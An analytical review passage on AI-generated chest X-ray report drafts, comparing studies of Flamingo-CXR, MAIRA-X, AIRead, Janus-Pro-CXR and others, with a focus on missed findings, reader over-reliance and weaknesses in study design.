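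### Flamingo-CXR against the original reports

Automated scores couldn't show whether Flamingo-CXR's drafts were good enough to use, so Tanno and colleagues had 16 certified radiologists in India judge 554 cases, most of them abnormal. The cases came from an American hospital (304) and a hospital group in India (250). For each case, two radiologists saw the X-ray, the AI draft and the original report, without knowing which report was the AI's. They said which report they preferred or whether the reports were equally good.

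In the version that Nature Medicine published in 2024, the radiologists rated the draft as preferable or equivalent in 56.1% of the American intensive-care cases and 77.7% of the Indian ones. The figures in the 2023 preprint were 43% and 60%. The preprint also included a looser count, which required this rating from only one of two radiologists, and the draft met that standard in over 60% of cases in both countries. A preference can also depend on wording, so these figures don't measure how many findings the drafts missed.

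Radiologists also checked both kinds of report for errors. The journal version gives these results for the Indian cases:

| Clinically significant error in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both reports | 24.8% |
| The AI draft only | 22.8% |
| The radiologist's report only | 14.0% |
| Neither | 38.4% |

Tanno and colleagues argued that humans and AI could complement each other, since many errors appeared in only one of the two reports. The table partly supports this. In the 14.0% of cases where only the radiologist erred, a good draft could have helped. But both reports also tended to have errors in the same cases. When the radiologist's report had a significant error, the AI draft had one too 64% of the time, compared with 37% when the radiologist's report had none. A radiologist struggling with an image is therefore more likely than usual to have a flawed draft. However, the two errors in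 a case may concern different findings, and some of the overlap may come from strict reviewers marking down both reports.

It is hard to tell from these numbers how often drafts omitted findings. Reviewers had to select a passage they disagreed with and say whether the finding, its location or its severity was wrong. They could select a phrase such as "lungs clear", but if a draft didn't mention a broken rib, they had nothing to select. Tanno and colleagues do report that the AI's errors often involved under-reporting, such as stating that there was no fluid when a small effusion was present. The model also had trouble counting, for example confusing one-lead pacemakers with two-lead ones.

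On abnormal American cases, the drafts averaged 0.41 errors each, compared with 0.13 for the original reports. On abnormal Indian cases, the drafts had slightly fewer errors than the originals, averaging 0.12 compared with 0.15. The researchers thought the American reports were harder to imitate because they were more detailed and followed templates less.

### What happened when radiologists edited the drafts

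The reviewers typed a replacement for each passage they disagreed with. Tanno and colleagues put these replacements into the drafts, and other radiologists compared the edited drafts with the original reports. This comparison included only drafts with at least one correction.

After a specialist edited the drafts, at least one of the two judges rated them as good as the original report or better in 80% of the Indian cases, up from 63% before editing, and in 66% of the American cases, up from 54%. In the remaining fifth of the Indian cases and third of the American ones, both judges still preferred the original report.

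Tanno and colleagues offer several reasons. Radiologists disagree with one another about any report. Some of the edits were clumsy, including one that replaced a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly". Editors may also have relied too much on the draft, or distrusted it when it was right, and so written less accurate reports than they would have alone.

Omissions may well have survived the editing more often than false findings did. The radiologist who wrote the original report had the patient's history and earlier scans, while the editors had only one frontal image. The editing form was also designed for replacing passages, so an editor who noticed a finding missing from the draft had no obvious place to add it.

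None of the editors reported the same images without a draft, so the experiment can't show whether the drafts caused them to miss anything. They didn't know an AI had written the drafts, and their task was to look for errors. A radiologist with a queue of patients probably reads a draft less suspiciously.

### Five models and a CT scan

Lim and colleagues used a better reference standard, chest CT. They collected the chest X-rays of 478 patients who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or breathing symptoms and had a chest CT on the same day. Five models each wrote a report from the X-ray alone. A program extracted the findings from the AI reports and the hospital's own reports, and the researchers compared them with what radiologists saw on the CT.

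In each cell below, the first number is the share of true findings that the reports left out, and the second is the share of patients without the finding whose reports listed it as present.

| Report written by | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion | Nodule or mass | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 39% / 15% | 57% / 3% | 79% / 3% | 79% / 2% |
| AIRead | 22% / 29% | 32% / 8% | 63% / 13% | 13% / 22% |
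| Lingshu | 84% / 11% | 79% / 10% | 99% / 1% | 13% / 38% |
| MAIRA-2 | 49% / 17% | 56% / 9% | 93% / 2% | 28% / 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% / 52% | 28% / 25% | 73% / 17% | 27% / 19% |
| MedVersa | 61% / 13% | 52% / 3% | 96% / 2% | 31% / 13% |

Some of these findings don't count as omissions in the sense used here, because a CT shows things that an X-ray can't. The CT readers counted nodules of four millimetres or more, many of which would be invisible on an X-ray. The radiologists and four of the models reported fluid around the heart in none of the 59 patients who had it. The radiologists also wrote very short reports, with a median of five words, and may have seen many of the enlarged hearts but not thought them worth mentioning.

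Many of the missed effusions must have been visible, though. AIRead, from the Korean company Soombit.ai, reported 138 of the 202 effusions, while the radiologists reported 87. AIRead therefore reported at least 51 that the radiologists left out. Few of these can have been correct by chance, because it reported an effusion in only 8% of patients who had none.

AIRead's extra real findings came with extra false ones, in a ratio that varied by type of finding. Compared with the radiologists, it reported 51 more real effusions and 15 more false ones. For nodules and masses, it reported 18 more real ones and 35 more false ones, so a radiologist working from its drafts would have to reject about two false findings for each real one gained.

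MedGemma, from Google, had similarly few omissions, partly because it listed possibilities. Its reports had a median length of 275 words, and it reported a lung opacity in half of the patients who had none. Among the less common findings, all five models and the radiologists missed all ten cases of miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through both lungs.

Three chest radiologists also graded every report on the RADPEER scale, without knowing its source. They gave the worst grade, for an unacceptable and clinically important miss, in 13.9% of ratings for the hospital's reports, 5.3% for AIRead, 16.8% for MedGemma and between 24% and 43% for the other three. The grades do not separate omissions from false findings.

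A clearly written draft can still miss findings, so readers can't rely on awkward wording to warn them of an omission. The reviewers rated the language of Lingshu's reports as clear 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the radiologists' reports. But Lingshu missed all nine cases of pneumothorax (air outside the lung), including a large one that the other four models described.

Two of the senior authors hold shares in Soombit.ai. According to the paper, a colleague without ties to the company controlled the data and did the analysis. The hospital's radiologists were also under unusual strain, because a strike by junior doctors had left specialists to cover the emergency department from March 2024. This may be why the specialists' reports received the worst grade slightly more often (15.8%) than reports from the earlier period (13.3%), when residents wrote most of them.

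### Missing sentences and wrong sentences

Sharma and colleagues counted omissions separately. Nine radiologists reviewed 600 chest X-ray examinations, each with its original Mayo Clinic report and a MAIRA-X draft. Half of the examinations matched the usual mix of hospital patients, and the rest all involved lines or tubes. Three reviewers checked every report, sentence by sentence, without knowing who or what had written it.

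| Share of reports with | Original report | MAIRA-X draft |
|---|---|---|
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence error | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

The drafts did worse mainly on omissions, where the gap was 4.7 percentage points. The gap in sentence errors was 1.3 points, small enough to be due to chance.

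The reviewers counted an omission only when a whole sentence was missing. If a draft said "no pleural effusion" about a patient who had one, they recorded a sentence error, the same category as an invented finding. AI drafts often deny findings explicitly, so the share of drafts that left out a visible finding is probably higher than 12.7%.

For 82% of the 671 sentences that needed changing or adding, only one of the three reviewers identified the problem. The three most senior radiologists therefore looked again at every report that anyone had marked as having a critical error. By majority vote, they confirmed critical errors in 3.1% of the drafts and 1.2% of the originals. Sharma and colleagues describe the rates before this second review, 4.6% for drafts and 3.0% for originals, as comparable. The review lowered both rates, but the drafts' rate went from about one and a half times the originals'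 to about two and a half times.

Across both kinds of report and both kinds of error, reviewers most often corrected statements about partly collapsed lung (15% of errors), pleural effusion (12%), enlarged heart (10%) and the position of breathing tubes (9%). Effusions were also prominent among the omissions in the Seoul and Google studies. Effusions are common, and small ones are easy to overlook, so a model with a low overall omission rate could still miss many of them.

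### How residents and senior radiologists judged the drafts

Two senior radiologists and one resident reviewed each MAIRA-X report. The seniors had 5 to 29 years of experience after training, and the residents were all in their third year. Both groups passed about the same share of reports without changes. When they found errors, the residents called them critical more often, and minor less often, than the seniors did.

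Both groups rated the original reports above the drafts, the seniors by a wider margin. Sharma and colleagues suggest that experienced radiologists may be better at recognising errors in AI text. If so, a resident who starts from a draft would be more likely than a senior to miss its errors. Alternatively, seniors may be more used to the choices other senior radiologists make about what to mention. The study included only three residents, so neither explanation is secure. The reviewers also knew they were meant to find faults, so their ratings show what each group could notice, but perhaps not what it would notice during a night shift.

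### Harrison.Rad 1.5

In July 2026 the company Harrison.ai released its own evaluation of a newer model, which isn't cleared for clinical use, in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026). The model drafts reports on X-rays of the whole body and on mammograms. The company trained it on about 6.5 million studies, including extra examples of rare findings. It also trained the vision encoder to tell a true description of an image from false ones with almost the same wording, starting with easy contrasts and moving to harder ones. This addresses the problem of stock phrases, because a normal report and one that mentions a small nodule may differ by only a few words.

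The headline result comes from a mock version of the exam that British radiologists take to qualify. The company assembled 16 papers of 25 X-rays each, and a language model marked the answers. The fullest version of the system, HR1.5+, passed 10 papers, while the general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed none.

Every X-ray in those papers was abnormal, so the system couldn't lose marks by reporting disease in a healthy patient. The company also tested its systems on 70 papers in an older format, where about half of the images are normal. HR1.5+ passed 11 of these and the simpler HR1.5 passed 17. Mall and colleagues attribute the difference to HR1.5+'s detailed descriptions, which lose marks on normal images. An examination of only abnormal images also makes omissions less likely, since a candidate who knows that something is wrong will keep looking for it.

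For full chest X-ray reports, the ranking depended on the scoring method. The company's automated score compares the findings in a draft with those in the radiologist's report and gives no credit to a draft that denies a finding the radiologist reported. By this score, a small version of MedGemma came first with 50.5%, and HR1.5+ reached 43.1%. When a language model made the same comparison, HR1.5+ came first with 73.0%, and the small MedGemma reached 61.0%. Mall and colleagues consider the second method more reliable for these reports. They acknowledge that the automated score can credit a draft that misses a subtle finding. Language models also have difficulty with omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with consultation notes.

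Neither score separates omissions from false findings. The closest thing to an outside check is from 2025, when Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology evaluated the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1. According to Mall and colleagues, the evaluators found 65.4% of the AI drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists' reports.

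## A reader study of chest radiographs with and without drafts

To find out how an AI draft changes a radiologist's report, researchers need the same radiologist to report the same image with and without the draft. Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues did this in *Value of Using a Generative AI Model in Chest Radiography Reporting*, published in *Radiology* in March 2025. Hong was then at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston.

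Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a study in which five radiologists reported 758 chest X-rays in late 2023. The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection that covers 2009 to 2017. The radiologists wrote every report themselves in the first session, and in the second they started from AI drafts that they could edit freely. The drafts came from AIRead, the Soombit.ai model that Lim and colleagues also compared with CT scans. *Enhancing Radiology Efficiency with Generative AI in Chest Radiography* reports that the five differed in experience and subspecialty, but there were too few of them to show whether junior or senior readers gained more.

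Two other chest radiologists, each with over 20 years of experience, scored the reports from both sessions out of five for agreement and quality. For 258 of the X-rays, the researchers also checked the findings named in each report against the labels that come with PadChest, which served as the reference standard. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) considered this reference standard a high risk of bias. The labels may follow the original hospital reports, as they often do in public collections, and so leave out the same findings.

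### Reading time and report scores

The average reading time fell 42% with the drafts, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. It fell for both normal and abnormal X-rays. One radiologist, who distrusted the drafts throughout, took longer with them, but the others mostly welcomed them as a starting point.

Readers could have saved 14 seconds by typing less or by spending less time looking at the radiograph. These have very different consequences for missed findings, but we can't tell them apart using the reading times.

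The agreement and quality scores barely changed. The median stayed at 5.0 for agreement and 4.5 for quality, while both lower quartiles, the score that three-quarters of the reports reach, rose from 4.0 to 4.5. The drafts seem to have improved the weaker reports most. But a rater can take off half a point for either a missed tumour or a clumsy sentence, so the scores are a poor measure of omissions.

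### Omissions per hundred findings

Diagnostic Imaging's *Study* gives the sensitivity for five kinds of finding. The table adds the corresponding omissions per hundred findings labeled as present.

| Finding | Sensitivity, unaided | Sensitivity, with draft | Omissions per 100, unaided | Omissions per 100, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) | 84.3% | 90.8% | 15.7 | 9.2 |
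| Pleural lesion (in the lining around the lungs) | 77.7% | 87.4% | 22.3 | 12.6 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) | 56.8% | 74.7% | 43.2 | 25.3 |
| Lung opacity (any abnormally pale area of lung) | 28.8% | 51.3% | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| Nodule | 86.7% | 80.0% | 13.3 | 20.0 |

With drafts, the readers left out about 10 fewer pleural lesions per hundred and 22 fewer opacities. They left out about seven more nodules.

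Hong and colleagues attribute the loss to wording. On one X-ray, shown in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, three of the five radiologists reported a nodule when they read without the AI draft. The draft mentioned "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are small, hardened scars usually left by an infection. When the radiologists read with the draft, four used its phrase and only one still mentioned a nodule.

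Those four readers saw the spot, so this isn't strictly an omission, but they changed what the patient's doctor would read in the report. A nodule may need a follow-up scan, while a calcified scar normally needs nothing. If the draft was right, the readers spared the patient an unnecessary scan, but if it was wrong, it led two radiologists to drop a correct warning. The PadChest labels can't show whether the draft was right, though a CT scan could have.

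The drop in nodule sensitivity may also rest on very few images. If the researchers pooled the five readers' results, the denominator of each sensitivity is a multiple of five. The nodule figures fit 13 and then 12 detections out of 15, which would mean three X-rays with nodules and a net loss of one detection. They also fit 26 and then 24 out of 30, a net loss of two, the same as on the X-ray that AuntMinnie shows, if that X-ray was among the 258. Larger multiples of 15 are possible too. For lung opacity, the smallest numbers that fit are 23 and then 41 out of 80, so that gain reflects at least 18 more detections.

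Wording could also explain some of the gains, and this possibility deserves as much attention as the authors' explanation of the loss. It is hard to believe that radiologists who named 87% of the nodules failed to see 71% of the opacities, which are often larger. They may have described the pale area as "pneumonia" or "infiltrate", and the check may not have counted those words. If AIRead's drafts used words closer to the labels, sensitivity would rise even if the radiologists saw nothing new. Some of the 22 points probably come from this, but how much depends on how strictly the researchers matched words.

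### Which readers got worse

Across all findings, the readers' sensitivities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% unaided and from 71.1% to 80.8% with drafts. The weakest unaided reader missed about 46 of every hundred findings alone and at most 29 with drafts. The top of the range hardly changed, but the ranges don't show whether the reader who scored 80.7% alone stayed at that level with drafts or dropped, possibly to as low as 71.1%.

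At least one reader lost specificity with the drafts. Specificity is the share of absent findings that a reader correctly leaves out of the report. The highest specificity among the readers was 93.4% without drafts and 87.3% with them, so the reader who scored 93.4% went from about 7 false findings per 100 absent findings to about 13 or more. The lowest specificity hardly changed, from 84.9% without drafts to 85.2% with them.

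Hong and colleagues wrote that the readers' performance became "somewhat homogeneous" with the drafts. The range of their specificities narrowed from 8.5 percentage points to 2.1. One would expect this if the readers kept most of the AI text, because their reports would then be versions of the same draft and share its omissions. A hospital that relies on a second radiologist to catch findings the first one missed would lose some of that protection if both worked from the same draft.

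### Unaided reading came first

All five readers worked alone in the first session and with drafts in the second. By the second session, the readers had already reported 758 X-rays on the study's software and had seen these images before. The measured saving of 14.4 seconds therefore combines the effects of the draft and the session order.

To correct for practice, studies usually have half the readers start with the drafts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draft saves 9.4 seconds and practice saves 5. Readers who begin unaided get both benefits in their second session, so the draft appears to save 14.4 seconds. Readers who begin with drafts have had practice by the time they read unaided, so the draft appears to save only 4.4 seconds. The average is 9.4 seconds, the true effect. The calculation assumes that practice helps both groups equally.

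A long gap between the sessions, called a washout period, solves only part of the problem, because readers forget the images but still know how to use the software and what kind of report they are expected to write. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues considered session order and washout under "flow and timing", where they rated the study at low risk of bias. That rating seems generous for a study with a fixed order. *Enhancing Radiology Efficiency with Generative AI in Chest Radiography* lists as a limitation that the sequential design may have influenced the results, particularly the shorter reading times.

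Other studies have dealt with order in different ways. In a 2023 experiment at Seoul National University, 30 readers interpreted 120 chest X-rays, half of them from lung cancer patients, and then read them again with AI help. Some had an accurate AI system and others a less accurate one, and the readers didn't know that there were two (Imaging Technology News, 2023). Those with the accurate system improved more. Both groups had the same practice, so practice can't explain the difference. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* instead assigned 20 radiologists to different conditions at random.

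The order of the readings explains the changes in accuracy less well than it explains the time saved. Practice alone wouldn't have led four readers to write "granulomatous calcifications", and it would be unlikely to bring five readers' specificities so close together. The drafts clearly influenced what the readers wrote. It is less certain how much they improved sensitivity, because a second look at the same X-ray could also reveal findings the reader had missed.

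### Selected cases and company ties

The readers saw only one X-ray per patient. In an editorial published with the study, Paul Babyn and Scott Adams of the University of Saskatchewan pointed out that AIRead also works from a single X-ray and doesn't consider the patient's clinical context. Radiologists in a hospital have earlier images and the clinical context, and comparing an X-ray with last year's often shows that a nodule is new. Readers who can make that comparison might catch more of a draft's omissions than the five in the study could.

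The laboratory setting probably enlarged the time saving too. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (2023) timed 11 radiologists during ordinary work in 2021, with detection software visible for two months and hidden for two. They took 14.8 seconds per chest X-ray without the software and 13.3 seconds with it. Even the slower time was less than half the 34.2 seconds in Hong's first session. The software didn't write drafts, so the two savings aren't directly comparable, but a radiologist who needs only 15 seconds per X-ray couldn't save 14 seconds, as Hong's readers did, and still read the image.

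The study's authors included researchers from Soombit.ai and Kakaocorp, both Seoul companies. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues report that the corresponding author disclosed a job with the developer, and they lowered the study's evidence grade to C because of this conflict of interest. The conflict doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it makes the choices about labels and wording more important, because small changes in them can move sensitivity by several points.

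### Acceptance rose during a second study

In September 2025, Hong and colleagues published another reader study in the Journal of the American College of Radiology. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes how five radiologists read 756 public chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR, a research model from Kakao Brain. The drafts contained only findings, with no impression. Two other radiologists judged the quality of the results.

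Reading time in the second study fell by about a quarter, from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end. The readers had drafts from the beginning, so drafts alone can't explain the change, but practice can. If practice also saved 6.5 seconds in the first study, it would account for 45% of the 14.4 seconds saved there. This estimate is rough because readers in the second study were partly learning to work with drafts, which nobody could learn in the first study's unaided session.

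The two studies may also overlap. They have almost the same number of X-rays and the same number of readers. Their models also seem closely related, since AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* attributes KARA-CXR to Soombit.ai. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues list the Radiology study as using 756 X-rays and KARA-CXR. Counting the two studies as independent evidence would be unwise.

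The readers also became more willing to sign drafts unchanged, approving 54.6% without edits at the start of the study and 60.2% at the end. Over the whole study, they approved 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays unchanged, but only 52.6% for abnormal ones. A shift in the mix of cases seems unlikely to explain the rise alone, because the share of normal X-rays would have had to grow by about 34 percentage points.

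### Better-judged trust or falling vigilance

Acceptance may have risen because the readers learned when to trust the drafts. They may have begun by rewriting sentences that were already correct, then stopped once they saw that the changes made no difference. The measure counts any edit as a rejection, so a reader who simply stops changing "heart size normal" to "normal heart size" will accept more drafts without making the signed reports any worse.

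The readers may instead have checked less carefully. After a few hundred drafts, most of them fine, a reader may skim the image and sign. Hong said in *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, that revising a draft can be as burdensome as writing a report from scratch, or more so, which could give readers a reason to accept drafts unchanged. She also listed automation bias, or over-reliance, among the unsolved problems.

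Both explanations predict the same acceptance rate. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 drafts are correct and 350 contain an error:

| | Correct drafts signed unchanged | Faulty drafts signed unchanged | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the study | 500 | 46 | 54.6% |
| End, if readers judge the drafts better | 556 | 46 | 60.2% |
| End, if readers check less carefully | 500 | 102 | 60.2% |

The numbers of correct and faulty drafts are invented, but the acceptance rates are real. In the last row, the readers accept more than twice as many faulty drafts as before, and the share they catch drops from 87% to 71%.

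Hong and colleagues wrote that the greater ease with unedited drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. They called for studies in working hospitals to test whether long exposure to AI drafts changes the standard that radiologists apply. Median quality scores would be a poor way to detect such a change, since 56 extra faulty reports in a thousand could leave the median unchanged.

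The time saved does not settle the question either. Even if each newly accepted draft had saved the reader a full 30 seconds, that would explain only 1.7 seconds of the 6.5-second fall in the average. The other 4.8 seconds must have come from drafts that the readers would have edited or accepted anyway. They either edited those drafts faster or spent less time looking at the images.

Some evidence suggests that readers' trust became better judged. In the 2023 Seoul experiment, readers changed their answers more often with the more accurate AI system, although nobody had told them that the systems differed. Radiologists can also be too suspicious at first. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes an eye-tracking study in which six readers reported low trust in the AI model, and it warns that radiologists may override correct suggestions from a system they are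 told is experimental. KARA-CXR was for research only, so the initial acceptance rate of 54.6% may have been too low.

Other panels have accepted more AI drafts than that. Hong cites a study in which chest radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI reports without modification. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes another study, in which acceptance was 70.5% for AI reports and 73.3% for reports written by radiologists. But the readers in Hong's own study had mostly abnormal X-rays, for which fewer drafts deserve acceptance. The reviewers in the 70.5% study also recorded missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports, so a high acceptance rate does not guarantee that the drafts are complete.

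To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure acceptance separately for correct and incorrect drafts, using a reference standard independent of both the draft and the reader. If readers are getting better at judging which drafts to trust, only their acceptance of correct drafts should rise. Researchers could also remove a known finding from some drafts, randomly place those drafts early or late in the session, and compare how many of the missing findings readers restore at each point. Eye tracking could show whether readers who accept more drafts still search both lungs or look only at the areas the draft mentions.

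The researchers could also have the radiologists read without drafts again at the end. If the radiologists' habit of searching had weakened, they might miss findings they would have caught before the study. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* tracked nodule reporting over three phases around the withdrawal of AI help. The share of examinations with a reported nodule fell from 37.8% to 26.5%, then rose to 43.2%, with most of the change in nodules of five millimetres or less. The study had no independent record of which nodules were real, so the fall could mean more missed nodules or fewer false positives.

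## Trainees who start from an AI draft

Hong's study couldn't separate the effect of drafts on juniors from the effect on seniors. A trial in three Chinese hospitals enrolled only juniors. No resident reported the same X-ray twice, so neither memory nor session order can explain the trial's results.

### The Janus-Pro-CXR trial

Janus-Pro-CXR is a small drafting model that researchers in Wuhan built on Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needs only a laptop and one or two seconds per X-ray, so hospitals with little equipment could run it. The researchers trained it on about 384,000 images from public collections and then on 11,156 from 27 Chinese hospitals, partly to teach it the local writing style.

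*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes the trial, which took place in Wuhan, Zhengzhou and Luoyang. The researchers randomly split 20 residents with one to three years' seniority into two groups of ten. They enrolled 296 patients with suspected chest disease. For each patient, one resident from each group reported the X-ray. The resident in the AI group pasted the AI draft into the usual reporting system and edited it, while the other resident wrote the report without AI. Both could read the patient's history. Senior radiologists then reviewed and revised the reports before the hospital released a final version.

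Five radiologists with 8 to 15 years' experience judged the residents' reports, using the signed reports as the reference standard. They scored quality out of five and agreement on a scale based on RADPEER, though here a higher score is better.

| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Preferred by at least three of the five experts | 45.7% | 54.3% |
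| Time per report | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |
| Patients reported as having pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The preference result is weaker than it looks. The experts had to choose one report from each pair, so 54.3% means most of them favoured the report written with AI help for about 161 patients and the other report for 135. Tossing a coin for each patient would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

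The unedited drafts did much worse, with most of the experts preferring them to a resident's report for only 30.4% of patients. The residents must therefore have improved the drafts a good deal, but the published results don't show whether the improvement came from adding missed findings, deleting false ones or rewording sentences.

Drafts saved 27 seconds per report, or 18%. That is less than half the percentage saving in Hong's first study, where practice probably accounted for some of it. For X-rays with three or more findings, the average time fell from 197.6 to 165.1 seconds. The researchers calculate that a radiologist who reads 200 chest X-rays a day would save 90 minutes, but their readers were residents, and a faster reader would have less time to save.

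### What a quarter of a point could mean

The average gain in quality was a quarter of a point, or about 74 points across 296 patients. Those points could have come from 74 reports that each gained one point for clearer wording, or from 18 or 19 reports that went from the lowest score to the highest because the resident no longer missed a serious finding. Only the second would matter much to patients.

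The worst reports may have improved most. Quality scores were higher on average and varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 0.80 to 0.50, which suggests fewer very poor reports. Fewer omissions could well be part of the explanation, since a report that misses something obvious would get a low score.

Style is also a factor in the scores. The model was trained on Chinese hospital reports, and in a separate test the experts had difficulty telling its writing from the published reports. The experts in the trial scored the residents' work against reports in the same style, so a first-year resident who kept the draft's phrasing could gain marks without finding anything new.

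The gain is also less certain than the published interval of 0.22 to 0.28 implies. *From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gave an interval of 0.16 to 0.33 for almost the same gain. The later interval is about as narrow as would be expected if the researchers had counted the five experts' scores for each patient as five independent results. Neither interval allows for the small number of residents. With ten in each group, two or three unusually good residents could explain some of the difference.

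### Omissions and the senior's final report

The researchers wrote that better reports can directly reduce missed diagnoses, but they didn't count omissions separately. The closest figure is for pneumonia, which residents with drafts reported in about 155 patients and residents without them in about 107. Since both groups reported on the same patients, at least one group was wrong about many of these cases. The drafts prevented many omissions if the extra 48 patients had pneumonia, but if not, they added 48 false findings, and some of those patients might have received antibiotics they didn't need.

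The researchers' third explanation is that drafts made the residents more confident. In their example, a resident who would have written "possible bilateral bronchitis" instead wrote "bilateral bronchitis", but had seen the abnormality either way. A CT scan or the patient's later course could have shown which explanation was right, but the trial used the signed report as its reference standard.

The seniors wrote the signed reports after reading the residents' versions, so the signed reports could also share the drafts' omissions. The model was weak on fractures, oedema and thickening of the lining around the lungs, so a resident relying on its drafts would be most likely to miss these findings.

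The trial can't show whether the drafts changed the final reports that patients' doctors read. The researchers suggest that seniors may need to make fewer changes to reports that began as AI drafts, but they did not count the changes or compare the seniors' final reports. A senior who catches every omission would release the same report either way, so the drafts would only save time. But seniors might start to check less closely if they have less to correct. The trial also produced two independent readings of every X-ray, a safeguard that most hospitals couldn't provide in routine work.

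### Free text, a blank form and a form filled in by AI

Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) counted missed findings and tracked the readers' eyes in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, published in *Radiology* in 2026. Six of the eight readers said they had little trust in the AI model.

The eight readers worked at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. Each reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays from intensive care three times, with at least two weeks between sessions. In the first session they typed free text. In the second they filled in a form that asked about five findings: an enlarged heart, congestion, fluid around the lungs, lung opacities and partly collapsed lung. In the third they used the same form with the AI model's answers already filled in. The model was an image classifier that graded the five findings, so its draft contained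 no sentences. The reference standard was the majority view of six expert radiologists.

Khoobi and colleagues classed two medical students and two new residents as novices. These four had reported 75 chest X-rays on average, while the other four readers, all residents, had reported about 4,500 each. None of the eight was a qualified specialist, so the results don't extend to senior radiologists. Other experiments have tested how seniors respond to AI advice.

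Accuracy in the table is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the experts and 1 for perfect agreement. The version used here penalises large errors in severity grade more than small ones. The missed and false findings are totals for the four readers in each group.

| Readers and method | Accuracy | Seconds per X-ray | Seconds of gaze on the image | Missed findings | False findings |
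|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, free text | 0.54 | 114 | 28.4 | 78 | 196 |
| Novices, blank form | 0.54 | 51 | 16.5 | 37 | 291 |
| Novices, AI-filled form | 0.71 | 31 | 8.8 | 36 | 161 |
| Non-novices, free text | 0.62 | 62 | 8.1 | 59 | 175 |
| Non-novices, blank form | 0.66 | 24 | 6.1 | 70 | 160 |
| Non-novices, AI-filled form | 0.71 | 19 | 6.5 | 53 | 150 |

The novices' omissions fell from 78 in free text to 36 with the AI-filled form, but nearly all of that drop came with the blank form, so comparing only free text with the AI-filled form would overstate the AI's effect. The form listed all five findings. The novices had been asked to cover the same five in free text, but it seems they often forgot one or left it out when unsure.

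The novices also reported 95 more false findings with the form. Their accuracy score stayed at 0.54 despite two large changes in opposite directions. The AI's answers then reduced false findings from 291 to 161 but hardly changed the number of omissions.

The pattern was different for the non-novices, who missed 59 findings in free text, 70 with the blank form and 53 with the AI's answers. Every entry on the blank form started at "none" or "normal", so a quick reader could have left a few of these defaults in place, but the difference of 11 findings among four readers may be chance. So the AI seems to have helped the more experienced residents find abnormalities and the novices rule them out.

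This is also relevant to the Wuhan trial. An AI draft covers the lungs, heart and bones in order, so it reminds the resident of each area even when its content is wrong. The residents in the other group wrote their reports on their own. Without a third group that had a blank checklist, nobody can tell how much of the gain in quality came from the model's reading of the X-ray.

Khoobi and colleagues couldn't rule out order effects, because everyone used the three methods in the same order. They argue that recall of the images played little part, since accuracy did not change between the first and second sessions. This argument is weak for the novices. Their omissions halved between those sessions and their false findings rose by half, so they were reading differently the second time. The form is the most likely reason, but these beginners, who had read an average of 75 X-rays, may also have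 changed their habits with practice.

### Where the readers looked

The novices looked at each X-ray for 28 seconds when they wrote free text and nine seconds when they used the AI-filled form. The non-novices spent six to eight seconds with every method, and the differences between their sessions were small enough to be due to chance. By the end, the novices looked at each image for almost as short a time as residents who had seen sixty times as many X-rays.

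Khoobi and colleagues mostly interpret the shorter gaze as efficiency, because accuracy rose as viewing time fell. They also warn that novices depended on the form for guidance, which could encourage over-reliance. A novice may need only a few seconds because the answer is already on the screen, and their gaze time would then be about the same as that of a skilled reader who has learned from practice where to look.

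Maps of the readers' gaze show that, with both versions of the form, readers concentrated on the middle and lower lungs and the heart, where the five findings appear. They paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and the areas outside the lungs and heart. This is a concern for cases like Reader B's nodule, which was at the top of a lung, behind the collarbone.

The study could not record the consequences, because its form and the experts' reference standard covered only the same five findings, which did not include nodules, broken ribs or air outside the lung. Missing a nodule in the third session would not have lowered a reader's score. The table therefore counts only misses among those five findings, and a fuller count might have been less favourable to the form. The hospital's ordinary form has further screens for other abnormalities, so the narrowing may be milder in daily work.

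### Why the AI alone did better

The AI model alone scored 0.81, but the readers who started from its answers scored 0.71. They could have matched the model by changing nothing, so on balance their changes made the reports less accurate.

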